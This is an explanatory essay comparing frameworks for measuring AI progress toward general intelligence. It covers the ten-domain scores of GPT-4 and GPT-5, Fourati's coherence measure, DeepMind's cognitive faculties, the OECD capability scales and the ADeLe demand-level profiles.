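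Hendrycks and colleagues attribute GPT-4's lost points in reading and writing partly to its small context window and imprecise working memory, which made long documents hard to read and proofread. Yet GPT-4 received the maximum score for working memory with text. The researchers acknowledge that the ten abilities depend on one another and that many of the tests draw on several at once.

The pass marks also differ in how they relate to human performance. The 86% mark for deduction is the human level on that test, but many others are round numbers such as 80% or 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a degree. They give no total for an actual person, but a typical graduate would probably lose quite a few points. One storage test, for example, requires recalling at least 90% of a list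 of 10 to 20 words two days after seeing it. Full marks in algebra require solving competition-level problems, and the doctoral student who tried the MATH benchmark scored only 40% overall. GPT-5 was therefore probably closer to an ordinary educated adult on these tests than its 57% suggests.

### What changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each point in the table is one percentage point of the total.

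| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | +30 |

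Progress was clearly uneven, but the last column is a poor measure of how fast each ability improved. Knowledge rose by only one point, partly because GPT-4 was already two points from the maximum. GPT-5 reached the maximum in mathematics, so later progress there could not raise the score.

At least 12 of the 30 new points came from handling images and sound, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-4 as unable to do. These points include all the gains in vision and hearing, and both new points in working memory. In hearing, GPT-5 earned all four points for transcribing speech and two of the three for its own voice, but none for rhythm, judging music or telling speech sounds apart. Hearing and mathematics both rose by six points, but the gain in hearing came from adding audio input.

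The seven points for reasoning are better evidence of a new ability. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, and half marks for induction. The induction test uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker completes a visual pattern. Graders give the model the puzzles once in words and once in pictures. Each version earns one point if the model does at least as well as the median person and two if it reaches the 90th percentile. The puzzles come from private sets, so the model is less likely to have seen them in training.

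*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that leading models did 15 to 40 points better on Raven's puzzles when given the same problems as text instead of pictures, and then outscored most people. (Adam Khoja also co-authored the AGI definition.) Khoja and Hiscott think perception, rather than reasoning, is probably holding the models back. They also describe an engineer's test in which enlarging ARC-AGI puzzles, without changing their logic, greatly lowered performance. Older Gemini models had a similar gap between text and images on the algebra questions, which later closed.

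Pass marks can hide a lot of progress. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five tests, including ClockBench and the spatial reasoning test SPACE. On part of SPACE, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. On MindCube, a test of spatial memory where the pass mark is 90%, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. Neither gain earned GPT-5 a point. But a model that moves from just below a pass mark to just above it gains at least a whole point, so a difference of one or two points between domains means little.

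The flat score for memory retrieval has a similar explanation. Six of its ten points are for fluency, such as listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute. A model gets none of the other four unless it hallucinates, or makes things up, on fewer than 5% of SimpleQA's questions without searching the web. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30%. Khoja and Hiscott note that Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less, so a profile based on another company's models could have shown more progress here.

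The speed score also stayed the same, but for a different reason. Both models earn three points for reading, writing and doing arithmetic faster than people. Most of the other tests are easy tasks that measure quick reactions or comparisons, often with pictures or sound. GPT-5 handles these slowly, and the longer reasoning that helped it with hard problems counts against it here because it takes time.

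### Capability contortions

Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero, because neither kept anything once a session ended. The grader shows the model something in one session and asks about it in a new one, usually after the equivalent of 48 hours of other experiences, with external tools switched off. The model might have to name a face, retell the plot of a 3,000-word story, use a cipher it has learned or repeat a limerick word for word.

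Users often get round this by putting everything the model needs, such as all the code for a program, into its context window. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a capability contortion, in which a strength in one area compensates for a serious weakness in another. They object that very long contexts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that build up over days or weeks. The blog essay *Continual Learning* adds that information disappears when the context overflows, as with a household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

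Web search is a similar workaround for unreliable recall. A model that invents facts when it answers from memory may answer correctly when it can search. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search hides two problems. The model still can't reliably retrieve what it learned in training, and it has no updatable store of its own experiences, such as what a particular user told it last month.

Contortions are hard to distinguish from normal abilities. The LessWrong post *a bad definition of agi* (2025) argues that step-by-step reasoning in writing should also count as a contortion, because it uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. Yet the graders tested GPT-5 in a mode that can reason this way. Hendrycks and colleagues can't defend the distinction by saying that written reasoning stays within the model's context, because the long contexts they criticise do too. Their better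 argument is practical, that long contexts fail on long projects. But by that standard, a contortion could later count as an ability if it came to work reliably.

Products with persistent memory, such as GPT-6 Astra with its running notes, could still score zero on storage if the notes count as an external tool. The rules ban external tools but give only internet search as an example. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that real storage might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. On that strict view, a system that only takes notes would probably still score zero.

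If graders allowed notes, the score would probably rise. About five of the ten points need only text: following a user's preferences, carrying out a procedure learned earlier, recalling a story, recalling past conversations and repeating a short passage exactly. The other five at least partly involve faces, voices, films, sets of images or diagrams, which are harder to capture in notes. Earning all five text points would have raised GPT-5's total to 62%, but the model might miss some because it would have to decide what to write down before it knew the questions. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consulting firm Forrester wrote in 2026 that current models still did not adapt to a user's preferences over months.

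### How to combine the ten scores

GPT-5's 57% is the arithmetic mean of its ten domain scores, so high scores in some domains can hide low scores in others. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a model with perfect scores in nine domains and zero in memory storage. It would get 90%, but they warn that a kind of amnesia would severely limit it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation based on the generalised mean:

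M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores and p controls how far high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p falls, low scores count for more. At p = 0.5, we average the square roots of the scores and square the result. GPT-5's scores, written as fractions in the order the domains first appeared, are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their square roots average 0.70, and squaring that gives about 49%.

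At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. A single zero makes the product zero, so GPT-5 gets 0%. It also gets 0% at p = −1, the harmonic mean.

Fourati avoids choosing one value of p by averaging over the whole range from −1 to 1:

coherence measure = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

This gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati used an earlier version of GPT-5's profile, which totalled 58%. The same calculation on the final profile gives about 23%.

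Fourati replaces each zero score with one millionth, because a single zero would otherwise make the overall score zero at p = 0. With this replacement, his table gives GPT-5 16%. A floor of one hundredth would have given about 39%, so the 16% depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

The coherence measure is less sensitive to the floor, but it is extremely sensitive to whether a domain scores zero. The table compares GPT-5's actual profile with one that has a single point for storage. A model could earn that point by passing the test in which it repeats phone numbers, limericks and other short passages two days later.

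| Calculation | GPT-5 as scored | With one storage point |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1, arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 49% | 54% |
| p = 0, geometric mean | 0% | 49% |
| p = −1, harmonic mean | 0% | 37% |
| Coherence measure | 23% | 48% |

Gaining one point out of a hundred more than doubles the model's coherence measure. That increase seems too large to reflect how much more generally capable the model would be, particularly when the point depends on a pass mark and a grader's judgement.

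The penalty looks even harsher when Fourati also uses geometric means to combine the narrow abilities within each domain. GPT-5's hearing score falls from 60% to 1.4% if the abilities keep their original weights. He takes such drops as a sign that even 24% is optimistic. But 1.4% is a strange score for a system that transcribes speech as well as people do, even if it can't follow a rhythm.

Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its ARC-AGI-2 results, which were about 10% and 18% for two versions of the model. That agreement now looks like a coincidence, because GPT-6 Astra scores 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, while any model that scores zero on storage can get at most about 38% on the coherence measure, even with perfect scores on everything else.

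The result also depends on which abilities are on the list. When Fourati applied the measure to 17 benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, only about five points below its ordinary mean. None of those benchmarks tests long-term storage, so although the score is nearly three times GPT-5's, it doesn't mean Gemini 3 Pro is nearly three times as coherent. Fourati warns that no such percentage can represent progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

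The case for penalising gaps is strongest when a task needs all the abilities at once. A model that retains nothing from one day to the next would struggle to manage a month-long project, even if it were very good at mathematics. But the same gap hardly matters for translating a letter or proving a theorem in one session. No single value of p is correct for all these uses, which is a good reason to publish the whole profile. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend this, and Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence.

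### Graders, weights and human categories

Because people judge the tasks by hand, two graders could give the same model different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They think their descriptions are clear enough for others to do their own grading, and that readers can decide whether a grader's judgement was reasonable. This flexibility lets graders use new tests when old ones stop being useful, but it also makes small changes in scores hard to trust, especially since Hendrycks and colleagues don't report how closely separate graders agree.

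They defend equal weights as a way to reward breadth. In people, fluid reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, which might justify weighting it more, but they note that this may not hold for AI systems. They also acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. Even equal weights depend on how finely the list divides each ability. Memory, for example, takes up three of the ten domains. If we averaged those three into one and weighted the resulting eight domains equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to about 65%, but GPT-4's only from 27% to about 29%.

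The examples are in English, so a model could score 100% and still read poorly in Swahili. Some of the questions about culture also centre on the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues list these limitations and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

A deeper objection is that a list of human abilities may not suit machines. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a good reason to start with human abilities, but a weaker reason to treat the list as complete. The framework gives no extra credit for reading a million tokens at once or for knowing far more than any one person. This fits its aim of measuring human-level ability, but it means the profile can't show where a model has surpassed people.

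*a bad definition of agi* distinguishes the claim that some AGIs would score 100% from the stronger claim that every AGI must. The test could be useful for recognising AGIs if only the first claim is true, but requiring 100% could wrongly exclude a system that does everything an educated adult can but relies on separate parts, such as a model and a database. This objection works against the stronger claim but does much less to undermine the profile of scores, which can still show that the model alone remembers nothing between sessions.

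The total also does not measure distance to AGI under every definition of the term. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares this definition with two others, one based on how well a system performs across tasks and one based on how efficiently it learns new skills, and concludes that the three measure different quantities. This helps explain how Forrester could announce in 2026 that AGI had arrived, under its own definition, while listing the same lack of long-term adaptation for which GPT-5 scored zero.

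### Scores for newer models

In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5's 57% score is still cited, for example in Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, which uses it in discussing how close AI has come to general intelligence. But GPT-5 is several generations old, and its profile shouldn't be used to describe current models.

Other results suggest which points newer models might have gained. The point for adapting to new rules depends on a card-sorting test, and Haznitrama and colleagues found that several newer models reached the human range on such a test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on CharXiv, a chart interpretation test, and so passed the 80% mark on one of the five visual reasoning tests. But the best score on ClockBench a year after its launch was 66.7%, which was below the mark, so both visual reasoning points were still out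 of reach at that stage.

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, but they think storage needs a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in that forecast. The forecast depends heavily on storage, because a model with perfect scores in the other nine domains would still need more than half of the storage points to pass 95%.

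## Expert taxonomies and expert ratings

Memory storage matters so much to that forecast because Hendrycks and colleagues made it one of ten equal domains. Other experts divide up the same abilities differently. In March 2026 Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out ten "cognitive faculties" and a plan for measuring them in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. These rate AI on nine scales, but the ratings are based largely on expert judgement and cover models of the GPT-4 generation.

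### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues treat eight of the faculties as the building blocks of thought:

- Perception: taking in sights, sounds and text.
- Generation: producing text, speech or actions.
- Attention: focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- Learning: acquiring new knowledge and skills.
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time.
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions.
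- Metacognition: knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- Executive functions: planning, holding back habitual responses and switching between tasks.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

The definitions describe what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. For example, a system that recalls old facts but can't take in a new one has a learning problem, while one that takes in the new fact and later loses it has a memory problem. By these definitions, GPT-5's inability to keep anything between sessions was a memory problem, since it could use new information until the session ended.

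Under the plan, researchers first test a system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and pass an independent audit. A representative sample of adults who finished secondary school then does the same tasks. The resulting profile shows the percentage of those adults the system outperforms in each faculty.

Burnell and colleagues published three profiles, all of hypothetical systems. One system has some serious weaknesses, another beats the median person in every faculty, and the third beats everyone in the sample in every faculty.

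Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in some real situations. Most people would not meet that standard. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about 1 person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, about 1 in 11 would be. A system at the 51st percentile in every faculty would therefore be close to average in each but have fewer weaknesses by this standard than most adults.

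### The missing tests

Filling in such a profile requires suitable tests. Burnell and colleagues think useful benchmarks exist for problem solving, perception and knowledge of the world, although many are public and therefore open to contamination. They see large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The blog post announcing *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* adds executive functions to this list, for a total of five poorly covered faculties out of ten.

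To fill these gaps, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties. One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition described in Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). GAUGE checks whether a model that is unsure of an answer declines to give it. The researchers tested eight leading models with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

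A model's stated confidence may have little to do with how it acts. A blogger who also entered the contest, zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, suggests making the model bet instead. Suppose it wins $1 for a right answer, loses $3 for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If p is its chance of being right, answering pays on average when

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 > 0, which means p > 0.75.

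A model that answers is therefore acting as if it were at least 75% sure. Changing the stakes changes this threshold. The inference assumes the model aims to maximise its average winnings, which may not be true.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) takes another approach to metacognition. In one part, a model that has solved a problem must also explain which of the given conditions it needed and which were irrelevant. A model could be good at this and still bet recklessly, so two scores for metacognition may differ.

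zxsimon and a teammate won a prize in the executive functions track for Turn Bench, a set of simple games in which the goal or the rules change partway through. In one game, the player can gather gold directly or spend several turns building a farm that produces it. Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In another set of games, which resemble Pokémon battles, five human testers found the puzzles trivial, while some leading models struggled. Five testers are enough to suggest that a task is easy for people, but far too few to place a model on a percentile scale. zxsimon also doubts that the scores predict performance at real work. Psychologists have decades of evidence linking human test results to success in jobs, and very little of that kind exists for language models.

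*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) covers all five neglected faculties, with 452 questions in its main tasks: 98 on learning, 90 on metacognition, 116 on social cognition, 60 on attention and 88 on executive functions. The model also judges its own performance on every question, because the main aim is to compare self-monitoring across the five faculties. A sixth task came from the Kaggle contest.

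The contest also drew complaints from users of the forum Hacker News, who thought an AI had obviously written one of the grand prize entries, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. A test can be sound whoever wrote it, so this is more a criticism of the judging than of the benchmark.

These projects supply some of the missing tests, but a profile would require the same systems and the same large sample of people to take all of them. Google DeepMind's next Kaggle contest had a different aim, offering $50,000 in November for simple tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The contest should help with one problem Burnell and colleagues raise, that a model may give very different answers to the same question on different occasions.

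### The OECD's five levels

The OECD used a less demanding method, asking specialists to describe five levels of ability in each of nine domains. Level 1 covers things computers have done for decades, and level 5 is roughly full human ability or beyond. Separate teams wrote the scales, using different kinds of evidence. The teams ranged from one author for knowledge, learning and memory to 14 for social interaction.

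| Scale | Main evidence | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Benchmarks for about half of some 40 types of language task | 3 |
| Problem solving | Benchmarks, human tests and example systems for each level | 2 for planning programs, mixed for language models |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Analysis of how systems work | 3 |
| Vision | 120 applications and judgements of 32 component skills | 3 |
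| Metacognition and critical thinking | Estimated demands of questions in three benchmarks | 2 to 3 |
| Social interaction | Well-known example systems | 2 |
| Creativity | Example systems | Up to 3 |

The remaining two scales, manipulation and robotic intelligence, concern physical skills. The judgements for vision came from the authors' reading of the research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT-4o's answers.

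Each level describes a typical system, and a system's rating is the level that fits it best. In language, a level 3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings, draws on broad knowledge, handles some logic and social reasoning, and learns through further rounds of training. A level 4 system must also handle context well, work with speech and images as well as text, and cover some languages with little written material. Because each level covers several abilities, a system can be ahead on some and behind on others. ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got level 2 for social interaction, although ChatGPT was better at social memory and solving social problems, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity.

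In problem solving, the skills of a single type of AI system could fall at different levels of the OECD's scale. Language models could take problems written in everyday words, a level 3 skill, but the OECD's experts put them nearer level 1 for the kinds of problem they could handle. Planning programs reached level 2 and outperformed people in narrow areas such as logistics, but they needed someone to translate the problem into formal terms. Together, the ratings therefore describe AI as a field, whereas Google DeepMind's profiles would each describe a single system.

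Level 3 in language and level 3 in knowledge, learning and memory need not represent equal ability, because the levels aren't matched across scales. The language scale mostly describes what a system can do, while the memory scale partly describes how it works. On the memory scale, a level 3 system learns from huge datasets but can't learn in real time, while a level 4 system learns step by step from its surroundings. A language model with fixed knowledge therefore stays at level 3 however many more facts it knows. The top levels also differ, since level 5 in vision is the performance of ordinary human sight, but level 5 in creativity is the work of world-class creators, with the general population at level 4.

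So the ratings can't show that AI is equally good at language and memory, or that a rise from 2 to 3 is as large in one domain as in another. They are more useful for seeing what a system still lacks to reach the next level of a single scale. They are also out of date. The OECD published them as a beta version that it expected to revise, and their description of language models as poor at reasoning no longer fits systems that prove open conjectures.

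New ratings would not necessarily reflect that progress in mathematics. The problem-solving scale puts problems stated in a field's standard terms at level 2 and word problems at level 3, so the Riemann hypothesis seems to belong below a school word problem. Level 4 calls for everyday common sense, rapport with users and learning from experience, none of which a proof can demonstrate. A chart built on this scale would therefore show almost nothing of the largest advance of the past two years. The scale's designers ordered the levels this way because they thought most of the remaining difficulty lay in noticing a problem in a messy situation and putting it into a form that can be solved.

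### The same abilities under different headings

The table shows where each scheme puts some common abilities.

| Ability | Ten CHC-based domains | Google DeepMind | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reading and writing | Perception | Language |
| Writing | Reading and writing | Generation | Language |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Reasoning; problem solving | Problem solving |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | On-the-spot reasoning | Problem solving | Problem solving |
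| General knowledge | Knowledge | Memory | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Working memory | Working memory | Executive functions | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Remembering new things | Long-term memory storage | Memory | Knowledge, learning and memory |
| Understanding other people | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition | Social interaction |
| Judging one's own certainty | No domain of its own | Metacognition | Metacognition and critical thinking |
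| Speed | Speed | Measured separately | No scale of its own |

Google DeepMind splits mathematics between two faculties, putting arithmetic and basic algebra under reasoning and the use of mathematical techniques to solve problems under problem solving. Problem solving also includes common sense about space, time and causes, so GPT-6 Astra's score for it would combine near-perfect results on FrontierMath with much weaker ones on the everyday judgements in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. The combined score would fall somewhere in between, whereas a chart with a separate line for mathematics would show the gap.

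GPT-5's scores from the ten-domain list show how large the effect can be. The table sorts eight of the scores into the OECD's groups, leaving out hearing and speed, and gives the average for each group.

| Group | GPT-5's scores out of 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Reading and writing 10 | 10 |
| Problem solving | Mathematics 10, on-the-spot reasoning 7 | 8.5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | Knowledge 9, working memory 4, storage 0, retrieval 4 | 4.25 |
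| Vision | Vision 4 | 4 |

The gap between the best and worst score falls from 10 points to 6. The zero for storage, which was the most striking feature of the original profile, disappears into an average of 4.25. The overall spread shrinks as well. Statisticians can split the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a set of scores into two parts:

total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

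GPT-5's total unevenness here is 11.25, of which about 5.6 lies between the groups and about 5.7 within them. The group averages alone therefore leave out about half of the unevenness, and about nine-tenths of that half is in the memory group. Mathematics and reasoning contribute little because GPT-5 was good at both.

No scheme's divisions between abilities are uniquely correct, so the claim that a model is very uneven is incomplete without a list of domains. Psychologists justify the divisions in CHC theory by showing that human scores cluster that way. Machine scores may cluster differently, and Burnell and colleagues expect that some human faculties will not matter for AI and that AI systems will have abilities people lack. Using the same list for every model at least makes their profiles comparable. Changing the list between two generations of models could make progress look more or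 less even for reasons unrelated to the models' answers.

### The model or the whole system

A profile also depends on whether the test covers the model alone or the whole product, including its instructions, tools and stored notes. Hendrycks and colleagues switch external tools off when they test memory storage. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system with its built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their products work, that outsiders may be unable to separate the parts, and that a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product performs. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too.

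They concede that this makes a model's intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They also accept that tools such as web search can change what a test measures. Their minimum safeguard is to give human participants the same tools.

That safeguard works badly for memory. If the task is to repeat a list of phone numbers two days after seeing it, people's scores vary widely without notes, and a model with no added tools gets zero. When notes are allowed, nearly everyone gets full marks, and so does a system that saves files. The comparison is fair, but a percentile based on it would mean very little because the scores barely differ. The test would need harder tasks, such as deciding what to write down during a month of work without knowing which details will matter.

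In mathematics, the effect of tools depends on the question. Asked how many whole numbers below 1,000 have digits that add up to 10, a person needs a counting argument to reach the answer, 63, but a system that can run code can check every number. The question then tests elementary programming instead of reasoning. Running code may help less with a proof, although a system with a proof checker can find and repair its own faulty steps. Giving olympiad contestants the same checker would not make the comparison equal, because few of them would know how to use it.

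The two kinds of score serve different purposes. Someone choosing an assistant for a long project needs to know what the whole system remembers, while a researcher working on continual learning needs to know what the model retains without its notes. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its earlier reasoning, so the two scores can differ widely. If a chart used the standard software for one generation of models and software that preserved reasoning for the next, part of the apparent leap in reasoning would come from better record-keeping.

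## Profiles inferred from what each task demands

The schemes described so far mostly assign each test to one ability, but a single question often needs several, as olympiad problems do. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how much each question demands of every ability on their list. They then find how demanding questions have to be before a model starts to fail. They call their set of rated questions ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, and published a revised account in *Nature* in 2026.

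### Rating the questions

Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each rating one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high). Eleven cover cognitive abilities: attention, understanding text, expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, three kinds of metacognition, understanding other minds, and logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning. Five cover knowledge of the applied, formal, natural and social sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, which helps allow for contamination. Volume is how long a competent person would need to answer. A separate score, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a four-choice question gets 75%.

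Each rubric describes every level and gives three example tasks of each. In a classic false-belief puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look. The puzzle might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(level − 1) should be able to answer a question at a given level, or nearly everyone at level 1, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

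GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one rubric, so they would have needed roughly 2,900 to 5,800 hours to produce all of these ratings.

To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each rubric and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the settled ratings averaged 0.86, on an index where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion was 0.83. However, under the usual formula, two raters who always differ by exactly one level would also score about 0.83, and one level is supposed to mean a tenfold difference in how many people can answer.

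### From ratings to an ability

To measure one ability, such as knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues start with the model's answers at each demand level. They keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, work out the share the model got right at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k × (d − a)))

Here d is the demand level, k sets how steeply success falls, and a is the level at which the model has a 50% chance. The ability is the area under this curve from zero upwards, which works out as

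ability = a + ln(1 + e^(−ka)) ÷ k.

The second term is tiny for a capable model, so the model's ability is effectively the level at which it gets half the questions right. For a very weak model, the same term keeps the ability from falling below zero.

Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions hundreds of times would lower that average to below 40% but wouldn't change the curve or the ability of 4.3. An ability is therefore less sensitive than a benchmark average to the mix of easy and hard questions. It also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, as it would in factor analysis, which infers abilities from correlations among many models' scores.

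One of the rated questions is a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man. GPT-4o gave it these ratings:

| Level | Demands |
|---|---|
| 5 | Applied-science knowledge |
| 4 | Natural-science knowledge |
| 3 | Understanding text, logical reasoning, atypicality |
| 2 | Attention, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, quantitative reasoning, formal-science knowledge, volume |
| 1 | Expressing ideas, judging what one knows |
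| 0 | Learning and abstraction, understanding other minds, spatial reasoning, everyday knowledge, social-science knowledge |

The question's highest demand is for applied science, which includes medicine, so it belongs on that curve. Suppose a model's curve for applied science has its halfway point at 4.3 and a steepness of 1. Its chance of success on this level 5 question is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(5 − 4.3)), or about 33%. The chance would have been 57% if the question had needed only level 4 knowledge, and 79% at level 3. Judging by the ratings, a failure is more likely to come from a gap in medical knowledge than from trouble with the arithmetic.

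### What the benchmarks turned out to measure

The Civil Service Examination questions are meant to test logical reasoning, but they are also rated as demanding considerable skill in almost every other listed ability except spatial reasoning and expression. A model's score could therefore rise because its reading or knowledge improved. The reasoning section of LiveBench, a regularly updated collection of tests, has the same problem.

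TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA all test reasoning about time, but their questions are so similar in difficulty that they would barely show an improvement. Most of the 20 benchmarks require no spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds, so a high average across all 20 is almost no evidence of either ability.

### Fifteen profiles

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models: six from OpenAI, five Llama models and four small DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek models were distilled, meaning that developers trained them on the output of a larger model. Like OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, they had learned to write out a long chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before answering.

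Knowledge scores depended mostly on model size, with the largest models scoring highest and small and distilled models scoring much lower. Models trained to use a chain of thought did clearly better at logical and quantitative reasoning, even when they were as small as DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model. They also did better at understanding other minds, though that result rests on only about 300 questions. Spatial reasoning seemed to need both size and a chain of thought, because it got worse when developers distilled a model into a very small one.

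The three kinds of metacognition showed different patterns. At identifying relevant information, the reasoning models still had some success on the most demanding questions, while the others generally levelled off around level 4. At judging what one knows, the models had similar curves. This second result should be interpreted cautiously, because a model gets credit for a correct answer whether or not its confidence was justified. A test such as GAUGE measures this ability more directly by checking whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure.

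Training to reason could outweigh a large difference in size. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model answered 74.8% of all the questions correctly, compared with 68.3% for Llama-3.1-405B, which is more than 12 times as large. Zhou and colleagues told the other models to think step by step too, so the comparison isn't strictly between reasoning and no reasoning. But those models could write only 2,000 tokens per answer, compared with 16,384 for the reasoning models, so some of the difference may come from having more room to work. Increasing size alone brought diminishing returns. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only marginally more capable than the second largest.

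### Predicting success on new questions

A profile is more useful if it can predict how a model will do on new questions. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, to predict success from a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. They compared it with two predictors based on the question's wording, a random forest that used numerical summaries of the words and a small Llama model trained to make the same prediction.

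The table gives the chance that a predictor rates a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.50, and so would predicting the model's average score for every question. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word summaries | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
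| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels predicted no better than the trained Llama model, but training took 4 seconds on a laptop processor instead of 300 hours on a graphics chip. The demand levels had an advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word summaries did slightly worse than guessing. Their probabilities there missed the actual success rates by an average of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 and 12.1 for the two rivals.

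This is good evidence that the ratings capture something general about difficulty. It is weaker evidence for 18 separate abilities, because the six most informative demands predicted success about as well as the full set. The new benchmarks also still resembled exams, with text questions and answers that a grader could check.

Predictions also got worse for the strongest models. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. Even at its low reasoning setting, o1 answered 84% of the set correctly, which left few failures to learn from.

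The same shortage also affects the measured abilities. To make every curve fall eventually, Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary point at level 20, where they assume no success, and give it half the total weight. If a model still does well at level 5, its measured ability depends heavily on that assumption. Today's models would reach the limit of the questions' difficulty much more often than o1 did, even though the scales have no upper limit. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10.

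### Matching models to work

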